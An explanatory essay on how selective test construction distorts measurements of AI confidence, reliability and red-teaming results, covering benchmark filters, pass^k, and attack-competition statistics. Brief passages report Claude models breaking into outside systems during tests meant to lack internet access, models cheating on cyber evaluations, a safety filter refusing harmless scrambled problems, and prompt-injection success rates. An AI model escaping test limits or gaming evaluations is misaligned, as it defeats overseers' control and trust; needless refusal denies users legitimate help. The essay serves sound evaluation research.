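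Psychologists encountered this problem in studies of people long before language models existed. In the usual experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and then state their confidence, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. Confidence was usually higher than accuracy, and many psychologists concluded that human judgment is biased. For instance, *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) proposed that people look for evidence supporting the answer they have chosen and disregard evidence against it.

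### Trick questions and random cities

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that researchers should sample the tasks in an experiment as carefully as they sample the participants. In his approach, called representative design, a researcher defines an environment the participants know, such as all the large cities in their country, and draws test items from it at random.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, applied this idea to confidence, proposing that people who don't know an answer rely on a clue. For example, someone asked which of two German cities is larger may remember that only one has a team in the top football league. In West Germany, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. A person who has learned this from experience will be about 91% confident in choosing that city, and will be right about 91% of the time if such pairs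 are picked at random.

People who write quizzes like surprising answers, so they include too many questions on which the usual clues fail. If the football clue works for only 60% of the pairs in a quiz, the same person will still be 91% confident but only 60% accurate. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of asking whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone gets this wrong (it is Rome), so it is much more likely to appear in a quiz than the same question about Berlin and Rome. They found no earlier study of confidence that had drawn its general-knowledge questions at random from a defined population.

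To test the theory, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They asked 80 students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. On those, average confidence was 66.7% and accuracy was 52.9%, so the students were overconfident by almost 14 percentage points. On the city questions, confidence was 70.8% and accuracy was 71.7%.

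On the random city questions, students were no longer overconfident on average, but they still were at some levels of confidence. When they said they were certain, they were right 91% of the time on these questions and 72% of the time on the chosen ones. A second experiment, with 97 new students and a new draw of cities, gave similar results, with overconfidence of 15 points on the chosen questions and 3 on the random ones.

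The students also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly in each set of 50. Their estimates were on average about one too low for the chosen questions and about nine too low for the city questions. They seem to have expected a quiz to contain tricky questions and allowed for this when they guessed their total, but not when they judged individual answers.

### Whether the city questions were just easier

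In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that the random questions were simply easier. The students got 72% of them right, compared with 53% of the chosen ones. Psychologists already knew about the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence is larger on hard tests and often turns into underconfidence on easy ones.

Griffin and Tversky's own explanation for overconfidence is that people pay attention to how strong the evidence looks and too little to how reliable it is (summarised in Tversky 1992, *Decision Under Conflict*). For example, they are impressed by a warm letter of recommendation without asking enough about the writer's credibility. Griffin and Tversky also found overconfidence on hard questions about American states.

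In a 1991 study, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that were as difficult as their 50 general-knowledge questions, and students were overconfident on both sets. The researchers took this as evidence that selection causes overconfidence whatever the subject. But picking city questions that students often missed also made the test harder, so the result doesn't show whether selection or difficulty caused the overconfidence.

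Separating the effect of selection from that of difficulty requires comparing chosen and random tests that are equally hard. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, collected results from 95 groups of people who answered chosen questions and 35 groups who answered representative ones. They counted a test as representative only if its makers said they had defined a set of things to ask about and sampled from it at random.

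| | Chosen questions | Representative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Overconfidence on hard tests, matched at 65% accuracy | 10 points | 5 points |

People were equally confident on both kinds of test, as Gigerenzer's theory predicts, and nearly all the difference in overconfidence came from accuracy. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this difference. The last row compares tests on which people got 65% right, and overconfidence was still twice as large when somebody had chosen the questions. Each of the two figures in that row has a margin of error of 2 points, so the difference between them is unlikely to be chance.

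The matched comparison may understate the effect of selection. Some random tests are hard only because of an unlucky draw, so regression to the mean would explain some of the remaining 5 points.

Juslin and colleagues also argued that much of the hard-easy effect is a statistical artefact. Suppose someone takes two 20-question quizzes, has a 70% chance of getting each question right, and always states 70% confidence. By luck, they get 16 right on one quiz and 12 on the other. They look underconfident by 10 points on the "easy" quiz and overconfident by 10 on the "hard" one, even though their stated confidence matched their true chances on both. The limits of the confidence scale add to the effect, because a person who must state at least 50% confidence can't look underconfident on a test where they get half the answers right. After correcting some of their own data for both problems, the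 researchers could no longer distinguish the hard-easy effect from zero, but they warned that errors in the two corrections might add up.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, later made the point about luck general. If d is accuracy on a test and f is average confidence, then overconfidence is f − d, and its covariance with accuracy is:

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

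The hard-easy effect appears whenever this is negative, as it will be unless confidence rises and falls with accuracy to an unrealistic degree. Merkle showed that both perfectly calibrated people and people whose stated confidence is unrelated to the questions produce the effect, so we can't use it to tell whether people are biased. This weakens Griffin and Tversky's explanation, but it also means that Gigerenzer's theory gains little support from predicting the effect for some kinds of test.

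Selection probably accounts for most of the overconfidence on two-choice general-knowledge tests, but the debate has not shown that people are never overconfident. Juslin and colleagues accept that overconfidence is larger when people give a range that should contain some unknown number, and the studies they reviewed differed in many ways besides how the questions were chosen. In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, the philosopher Dorst (2020) sensibly concludes that psychologists should first work out how overconfident a rational person would look on a particular test, and then compare real people with that.

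### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam needs the same comparison. Phan and colleagues asked each model for an answer and its confidence in that answer, from 0% to 100%. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and reported the root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Across the eight models tested, this error ranged from 73% for DeepSeek-R1 to 89% for GPT-4o. Phan and colleagues interpret such errors as a sign of hallucination, meaning that the models confidently state false things.

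Humanity's Last Exam describes models' low scores as "partially by design" because of its filter. The filter also accounts for part of their calibration errors. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence each and gets 800 right. If a test maker keeps only the 200 it missed, the model's confidence on that test is 80% and its accuracy is zero, so its calibration error is 80%. The model could have avoided this only by knowing how the test maker had chosen the questions. Dorst uses the same construction to show that a perfectly rational person can look badly overconfident.

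Real models are more confident about some questions than others, which makes the error somewhat smaller. Suppose the model is 95% confident on 500 of the questions and 65% confident on the other 500, and is again perfectly calibrated. It misses 25 of the first group and 175 of the second. Its average confidence on those 200 misses is 69%, and so is its calibration error. In general, if c is the model's confidence on a question:

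average confidence on missed questions = mean of c(1 − c) / mean of (1 − c)

A calibrated model's average confidence on the questions left after filtering can't be higher than its accuracy on the whole pool, which is 80% in both examples. This gives a rough check on whether filtering alone could explain the results on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o's calibration error of 89% and accuracy of 2.7% imply that its average confidence was between about 82% and 92%. For filtering alone to explain that confidence, GPT-4o would have needed an accuracy of at least 82% on the pool. But the models together blocked only about 81% of the logged attempts, and one correct answer was usually enough to block a question, so GPT-4o's accuracy was probably much lower.

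This suggests, though not conclusively, that GPT-4o really was overconfident on questions of this kind. The exam contains only some of the questions GPT-4o missed, and the model may have been unusually confident on those. Some of its confident answers were also correct but marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. The organisers could measure the overconfidence much better by asking the models for their confidence on a random sample of all 70,000 attempts, including those the models got right.

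The way people write adversarial questions can add to the problem. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested how adding a misleading detail to graduate economics exam problems affected language models' answers. On the quarter of problems that the models had rated easiest, accuracy fell from 67% to 49%, the largest drop in the study. Part of the drop may be because the models had more correct answers to lose on these problems. Even so, a writer who keeps adding such details until a model fails will probably collect many mistakes on questions that the model rates as easy.

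The confident mistakes on Humanity's Last Exam can still be harmful. A chemist who is given a false answer stated with 90% confidence has been misled, however the question was selected. But the chemist also needs to know how often answers stated with 90% confidence are wrong, and a filtered exam can't measure that.

### Measuring confidence on unselected questions

To show that a model is overconfident, researchers need unselected questions from the target distribution. If the model answers 1,000 such questions with 90% confidence and gets 700 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. To find out whether overconfidence is worse on harder topics, researchers can use half the questions to measure each topic's difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. That way, a chance run of wrong answers in one half can't make a topic look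 harder and also make the model look more overconfident on it.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. This 9-point gap depends on the mix of tests, because most models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam but underconfident on science questions. The logic result covers 86 of the 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only questions to which every model gave a usable response.

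Their own test, LifeEval, avoids most of these problems. It gives a model a person's sex and current age, and asks it to guess their age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the real probability from US government life tables, so luck does not affect the score. They make a question harder by narrowing the range, without looking at any model's results.

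The five reasoning models were well calibrated on average, with 53.5% confidence and a score of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models had 66.5% confidence and a score of 52.8%, so they were overconfident by about 14 points. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, was overconfident by 27 points.

Averages hide some of the error because overconfidence on some questions offsets underconfidence on others. Across all the models, confidence was 34% for the one-year range, where the real probability was under 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%. The luck in Merkle's argument can't produce this pattern, because the score is a probability, not a count of right answers. The models adjusted their confidence too little as the questions got harder, though the reasoning models adjusted much better than the chat models.

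Two of the models were also tested on Humanity's Last Exam. On LifeEval, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was 8.5 points for GPT-4o and 3.1 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with calibration errors of 89% and 73% on the exam. The two tests calculate the error slightly differently, but that can explain very little of the gap. The subject probably explains some of it, since a model can be well calibrated on life expectancy and still be overconfident about obscure facts, such as details of hummingbird anatomy. LifeEval is a single narrow task, and the models may have seen the life tables in training, so its results don't show how well calibrated the same models are on expert questions.

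## Whether failures found by search are isolated or systematic

A model may answer a question wrongly because it lacks a skill, because the wording misled it, or by chance on one run. Someone who searches for failures will collect all three kinds, and they look the same in a screenshot. To tell them apart, a tester has to repeat the same question several times and then ask new variants written by someone who did not look at the model's answers.

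Jo and Wilson model the result on a question in a way that shows what each step does:

result = θ + s + ε

Here θ is the model's chance of a right answer averaged over all natural wordings of the question, s is the effect of the particular wording, and ε is luck. A person who rewords a question until the model fails is selecting for a low θ, an unlucky wording and an unlucky run. Repeating the question averages out ε, and rewording it averages out s. Wording effects are common. In 38 of 56 combinations of a small open model and a task, the benchmark's original wording scored systematically higher or lower than rewordings.

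If the model still does badly after both steps, it is weak on that question. Variants that also change the names, numbers or objects show whether the weakness extends to similar questions. But if a writer watches the model's answers and keeps the variants it misses, this is a second search for failures and doesn't show how far the weakness extends.

### Success at least once and success every time

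Two measures summarise repeated tries. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a customer needs the agent to work every time. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent runs succeeds (pass@4) is 99.8%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 41%. From n recorded runs with c successes, *τ-bench* estimates pass^k as C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and pass@k as 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). With one failure in six runs, the estimated pass^4 is 5/15, or a third, while the estimated pass@4 is 100%.

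Together, the two measures can separate flukes from weaknesses. Suppose two models both score 90% on ten questions. One has a 90% chance on every question, and the other always gets nine right and always misses the tenth:

| | Single try | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| One question always wrong | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The second model looks more reliable on pass^4, although its failure is the systematic one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) sets out the general inequality behind this for repeated runs that share some hidden condition. Pass^k is at least as large as the average success rate raised to the power k, and a large gap between the two means the runs are not independent. The same holds when questions differ in difficulty.

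Current models make both isolated and systematic errors. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested each model three times on 161 questions about scientific images. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% on all three tries, compared with 63% for Astra. These figures imply that between 29% and 44% of Kimi's wrong answers were on questions it got right on another try, compared with between 14% and 24% of Astra's. A randomly chosen failure by Astra is therefore more likely to happen again than one by Kimi.

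Some failures recur on every attempt. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of the 18 tasks in one class. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation, but a misunderstood instruction might be.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) builds both steps into a benchmark of easy questions. The Google DeepMind team started from social media posts of AI models making elementary mistakes, and grouped the mistakes under 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. One seed asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

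A seed had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries. The models were GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and two Gemini 3.1 models (Pro and Flash-Lite). Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could answer it without expertise, and that a failure would look absurd.

This filter is easy to pass because every question has 20 chances to produce an error. If each model has an independent 2% chance of getting a question wrong, the question passes with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. A question with a 20% error rate passes 99% of the time. In a pool of 900 questions with a 2% error rate and 100 with a 20% error rate, about 299 and 99 would pass, so each panel model would answer three quarters of the seeds correctly 98% of the time. The average error rate would rise from 3.8% in the pool to 6.5% among the seeds. A seed's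 inclusion in the exam is therefore weak evidence that any model has trouble with it.

The repeats and variants provide the better evidence. The final exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family consists of a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Models answered each prompt six times without web search or code. The strictest score, family pass^4, requires 16 right answers in a row, four on each prompt in the family.

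The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five had a family pass@4 of 100%, so none of them failed any family completely.

The fall from about 97% to 86% is much smaller than evenly spread errors would produce, so it doesn't show widespread unreliability. A model that got every prompt right 96% to 98% of the time would have a family pass^4 of 52% to 72%. Astra got 97.8% of single tries right, which would give 70% if its errors were evenly spread, but its actual family pass^4 was 92.4%. Its errors must be concentrated in a few families. If they all fell in the 7.6% of families it didn't complete, it got about 29% of its attempts in those families wrong. That rate is far too high to be a fluke, though it would still mean Astra got most of those attempts right.

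Whether errors are independent or concentrated also affects what the scores imply for longer tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most tasks with many steps, because small errors compound. If errors are independent, a model with 97% accuracy on each step would fail just over half of 23-step tasks. If errors are concentrated in certain kinds of steps, the model could complete much longer tasks that avoid those steps, but could fail almost immediately on tasks that depend on them.

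The 96% to 98% is probably too low an estimate for everyday simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues left out questions that the whole panel always got right and took their topics from well-known failures. The 85.8% has the same bias, and it also depends on the choice of four tries and four prompts. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 is probably also inflated, because the filter keeps questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

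The filter could also have affected the ranking, because the panel had two models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI. If only one company's models ever miss a question, and they miss it 20% of the time, the question passes the filter 83% of the time when that company has two models on the panel and 59% when it has one. The exam may therefore contain fewer questions that only OpenAI's models tend to miss, which could account for some of Astra's lead.

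The human comparison has the opposite bias because the selection rule excludes questions that people often get wrong. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each final seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models' single-try scores are still higher than that average. Comparing reliability would require people, like the models, to answer the same prompts repeatedly.

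Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, including 31% for misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% for miscounting objects. This share is high partly because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) contain an image. If only a quarter did, the same error rates would put vision's share at about 39%. But prompts with images also produced wrong answers about twice as often as prompts without them. That difference is better evidence of a real weakness than the 73%, which depends on the mix of questions.

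Selection also doesn't explain the concentration of errors, because that result comes from fresh runs on newer models than those in the panel. Faulty answer keys could explain a little of it. One wrong key makes a model fail an entire family, which lowers its score by 0.7 points, and the human check that Faisal describes covered the seeds. Separate scores for seeds and variants would help show how much of the remaining weakness extends beyond the questions that models had already failed.

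### Changing the names, numbers and wording

Researchers had used systematic variants before to argue that language models don't reason. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Because a rule produced the variants, nobody could pick the ones that models failed. All 25 models did worse on the new versions, although the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Adding one irrelevant clause to a problem lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

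The first of these results was weaker than it looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which could explain the drop in four of them. In five of the eight models, the effect disappeared under all four other prompt formats they tried.

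The other 12 models may also have been affected, because with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops, and tested no recent or proprietary models.

Newer studies find that the strongest models withstand most changes to a problem's form. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled problems from a high-school mathematics contest in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters in each word, and in nearly every case told the models how to undo the change. On average, accuracy dropped by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for some open models. Some of the larger drops may reflect a limit on answer length, because unscrambling a problem takes up space and the researchers counted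 any answer that reached the limit as a failure.

Models still have trouble when a question's substance changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four older or small models on 4,473 variants of the same 100 school problems. The stronger models coped well with rewording and typing errors, but all four did badly when a problem rested on an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer instead of objecting. More recent models have a similar weakness on harder tasks. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 scored 96.4% on unaltered scientific tasks and about 31 points less when the tasks contained invalid premises. GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower on the unaltered tasks but dropped less.

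### When a failure hides an ability

Claude 4.6 Opus did far worse in Golikov and colleagues' study than its ability would suggest, mostly because it refused to answer. It lost 52% of its accuracy on the scrambled problems, about as much as the weakest open models. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. In a table of scores, these refusals would look like a reasoning failure.

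The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in a 2020 article, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, that researchers should give humans and machines comparable tasks under comparable limits before concluding that a machine lacks a capacity. For example, image classifiers confidently name objects in pictures that look like static to people. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say "static", so their different answers don't necessarily mean that they see in completely different ways. When Firestone and a colleague asked people to guess which label the machine had chosen, they did much better than chance.

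The practical test is to remove a demand that isn't part of the skill, without giving away the answer, and see whether the failure goes away. What has to change depends on the cause. Długosz and colleagues found that phi-2, a small model from 2023, no longer had trouble with the new versions of the school problems once it could write a program to do the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably with calculation. But *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a method that relied on running code was the least robust of those compared on the same kind of variants. Running code can prevent arithmetic errors, but it doesn't correct an equation that the model set up wrongly.

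Tools for looking at images have equally mixed results. In one question from Artificial Analysis' test, the model must give the molecular weight of a faint protein spot in a picture. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture fourfold and answered correctly. Grok 4.7 looked at 20 views of the picture and still gave the wrong range, apparently because it measured the printed label instead of the spot. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. This suggests that many visual failures are errors of perception, which more reasoning can't easily fix.

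A failure that disappears under a better prompt still matters to people who don't know that prompt. It is evidence of how well the product works for them, but poor evidence of what the model could do with better instructions.

### What happened to GPT-3's famous mistakes

In one of the best-known failures of GPT-3, published by Davis and Marcus in 2020, the model was given a story in which "you" absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, try to sniff it despite a bad cold, and are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story by having you drink it and die. Davis and Marcus took this to show that GPT-3 did not understand that grape juice is harmless. But the original GPT-3 was trained to continue text, not to give sensible advice, and a story in which somebody sniffs a suspicious drink might well be about poison. The continuation could reflect poor common sense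 or a reasonable guess about the genre.

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published nonsense questions in *The Economist*. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. It also gave a record time for walking across the English Channel. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 was unaware that it had no idea what it was talking about.

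*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-3 rejected nonsense questions like Hofstadter's once its prompt told it to answer nonsense with a stock phrase and gave an example. This suggests that GPT-3 could often tell nonsense from sense but didn't do so by default. Hofstadter's questions were therefore good evidence of how GPT-3 behaved without such a prompt, but they only weakly supported his broader conclusion.

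Later models did much better on the published questions. GPT-4 answered all the questions that one blog post had collected from Marcus's critiques. Progress on nonsense questions was slower at first. Users found that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, would still invent a record for crossing the English Channel on foot. By 2023 Hofstadter said that the newer systems had shaken some of his core beliefs, though this is an expert's impression, not a retest.

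Critics suspected that OpenAI had fixed the famous questions one by one. The economist Gary Smith raised this possibility in 2022, after some of GPT-3's answers to his questions improved. The suspicion was reasonable, because OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for training, and many of the prompts came from users of its service, possibly including the critics. But the contractors' work covered tens of thousands of prompts, a tiny fraction of what people ask, and the models improved on a much wider range of questions. OpenAI's 2022 paper about this training also listed false premises among the mistakes that remained, which would be odd if the company had set out to fix Hofstadter's examples.

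General improvement seems to me a better explanation for most of the change than targeted fixes, but a right answer to a famous question is weak evidence for it because both explanations predict that answer. New questions of the same type are better evidence, because a targeted fix should help much less with them. The 2026 results on invalid premises suggest that the improvement was real but incomplete. Models still accept some false premises in mathematics problems and long scientific tasks, where such premises are harder to notice than in a question about moving a bridge.

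A fair retest uses the whole original list, including the questions the old model answered correctly. A retest of just the 70 failures that Davis and Marcus recorded can only show improvement. Because of regression to the mean, even GPT-3 would probably have got some of them right on a second run. Rerunning it would show how many, but OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024.

The new model should then answer each question several times in both the original format and the one it was trained to use. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two settings by counting how many tasks become consistently solved and how many stop being consistently solved. The same method would show whether a newer model no longer reliably answers questions that an older one did. Nonsense questions also need strange but answerable questions as a control, because a model that rejects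 everything unusual would get a perfect score on Hofstadter's list.

Finally, somebody who hasn't seen the model's answers should write new variants and keep them private until the test. If a model gets 98% on the published questions and 97% on the variants, the fix is general. If it gets only 60% on the variants, it has probably learned the published answers. Humanity's First Exam could make this comparison routine, since 112 of its prompts are public and 432 are private. If a developer trained on the public prompts, its model should improve more on those than on the private ones.

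## What red-teaming results measure

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, misbehave or reveal a dangerous ability. A developer can act on one confirmed fault, but readers who want to know how unsafe a model is need more than that, because a red-teaming result can refer to three different quantities:

- whether any failing input exists
- the share of attack attempts that succeed
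- the rate of failure in ordinary use

### One competition, three percentages

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. The organisers set up 22 models as agents in 44 simulated jobs, in areas such as finance and healthcare. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. Most reports on such exercises omit the number of attempts.

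| What the organisers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Forbidden behaviours that attackers produced at least once | 100% |
| Sessions in which an attack succeeded | 12.7% |
| Attempts that succeeded | about 3.4% |

The 100% shows only that failing inputs exist. The attempts average about 1,900 per combination of model and behaviour. If each of those attempts independently had a 1 in 400 chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time.

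The overall success rate of 12.7% depends on which attacks people chose. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks that reached the agent through outside data succeeded in 27.1%. These figures imply that about a third of the sessions used outside data. If half had, the overall rate for the same models would have been 16.4%.

Comparisons between models have similar problems. OpenAI's o3 joined the competition after the attackers had practised for weeks, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer, because the rates measure different things. If a model fails 1% of independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, so one tester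 could report 1% and another 63% for the same model.

### From attacks to ordinary use

Let a be the share of ordinary queries that are attacks, s the share of those attacks that succeed, and b the failure rate on all other queries. Then:

failure rate in ordinary use = a × s + (1 − a) × b

A competition estimates s, the share of attacks that succeed, for its own participants. It doesn't estimate a, the share of queries that are attacks, or b, the rate of failures that happen without an attack. If s is 3.4% and one query in 10,000 is an attack, attacks cause 3.4 failures per million queries. If one query in a million is an attack, they cause 0.034 per million. Outside the competition, s may be lower because most users are less skilled than the contestants, or higher because someone who finds a working attack can reuse it. And b could be larger than a × s, the rate of failures caused by attacks.

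A low failure rate can still matter, because a model that fails once in a million queries will fail about 1,000 times in a billion. A test of 10,000 random queries would have a 99% chance of finding no failures (0.999999 to the power of 10,000). As a rule of thumb, zero failures in n random trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so 10,000 queries without a failure are compatible with up to about 300,000 failures in a billion. Red-teaming can find such failures much faster than random testing, but finding one doesn't show whether it would occur once in a million ordinary queries or once in a trillion.

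A failure rate depends on its denominator, even when the count of failures is exact. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, a rate of one in 120 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, and among these the rate is one in 2.3 million. An earlier scan had found three of the cases in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, or one in 47,000. This last rate is the most relevant to someone planning another such test. The rate of one in 120 million is low mostly because so many transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do harm.

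### Searching for dangerous abilities

When a red team looks for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network, it tries to make the model succeed. A confirmed success shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions. A better method might reveal greater ability, so the result is a lower bound on the model's capability.

A lower bound on a model's success rate holds only for the conditions tested. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. If the runs were independent, its success rate in that setting is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The bound therefore applies to an easier task than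 the one AISI meant to set. Testers also have to check how a model succeeded, since AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and a red team then fails to find it. How far the reader should lower that estimate depends on how likely the search was to find the ability if the model had it:

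| Chance that the search would find a real ability | Probability of the ability after the search fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

A quick search that finds nothing should barely change the reader's mind. Testers could estimate the chance in the left-hand column by training a known ability into a model, hiding it, and seeing how often a red team finds it. Otherwise they have to judge that chance from the effort made, including how much computation the model could use. AISI has reported that raising its limits on computation changes both the measured capability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, so a model that fails under a small budget may succeed under a larger one.

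### Measuring effort

If every model fails eventually, it is more useful to report how much work the first failure took. The organisers of the 2025 competition measured this in queries, trying 4,700 selected successful attacks on 19 models. With one query, models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and within ten queries most were close to 100%. The models would all have looked equally weak if the organisers had recorded only whether each one failed, but the one-query results show clear differences between them.

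These numbers measure resistance to known attacks rather than the difficulty of inventing new ones, because the selected attacks had already succeeded. In the competition, a success took about 29 attempts on average. The test also has the same bias as other filtered tests, because its attacks came from successes against the competition's own models. Two of the 19 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, were not in the competition, which gives them an advantage of unknown size.

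Expert hours to the first failure are a better measure of how hard failures are to find, if the red team includes the hours of experts who found nothing. Suppose ten experts get up to 20 hours each. Six find a failure, after 10 hours on average, and four never do. They spent 140 hours in total for six failures, or about 23 hours per failure. Averaging only the successful experts would give 10 hours and make the model look more than twice as easy to break. If all ten had found nothing, their 200 hours would imply, by the 3/n rule, that a first failure takes at least 67 hours on average.

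This calculation assumes that an expert is equally likely to succeed in any hour, which is only roughly true because people learn as they go. The hours are comparable across models only if the experts have similar skill, tools and access, and the testers define failure the same way. If a first failure takes 2 hours on one model and 50 on its successor under those conditions, the successor is much harder to attack. The hours still don't show how often either model fails for ordinary users.

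### Forecasting rare behaviours

A developer can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure before seeing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's responses vary. A query that gets a safe answer today may have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p, and use it as follows:

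1. They draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the kind the model will receive.
2. They estimate p for each query, either by generating many responses and counting the harmful ones, or by having the model calculate the probability of one particular harmful response.
3. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
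5. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the size of rare floods from ordinary river records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight.

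With this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the forecast continues the pattern:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour |
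|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

A test that generated one response to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

The same method can forecast the chance that at least one of n responses is harmful, which is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms, where p is each query's chance of producing a harmful response. This can be high even if every p is small. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

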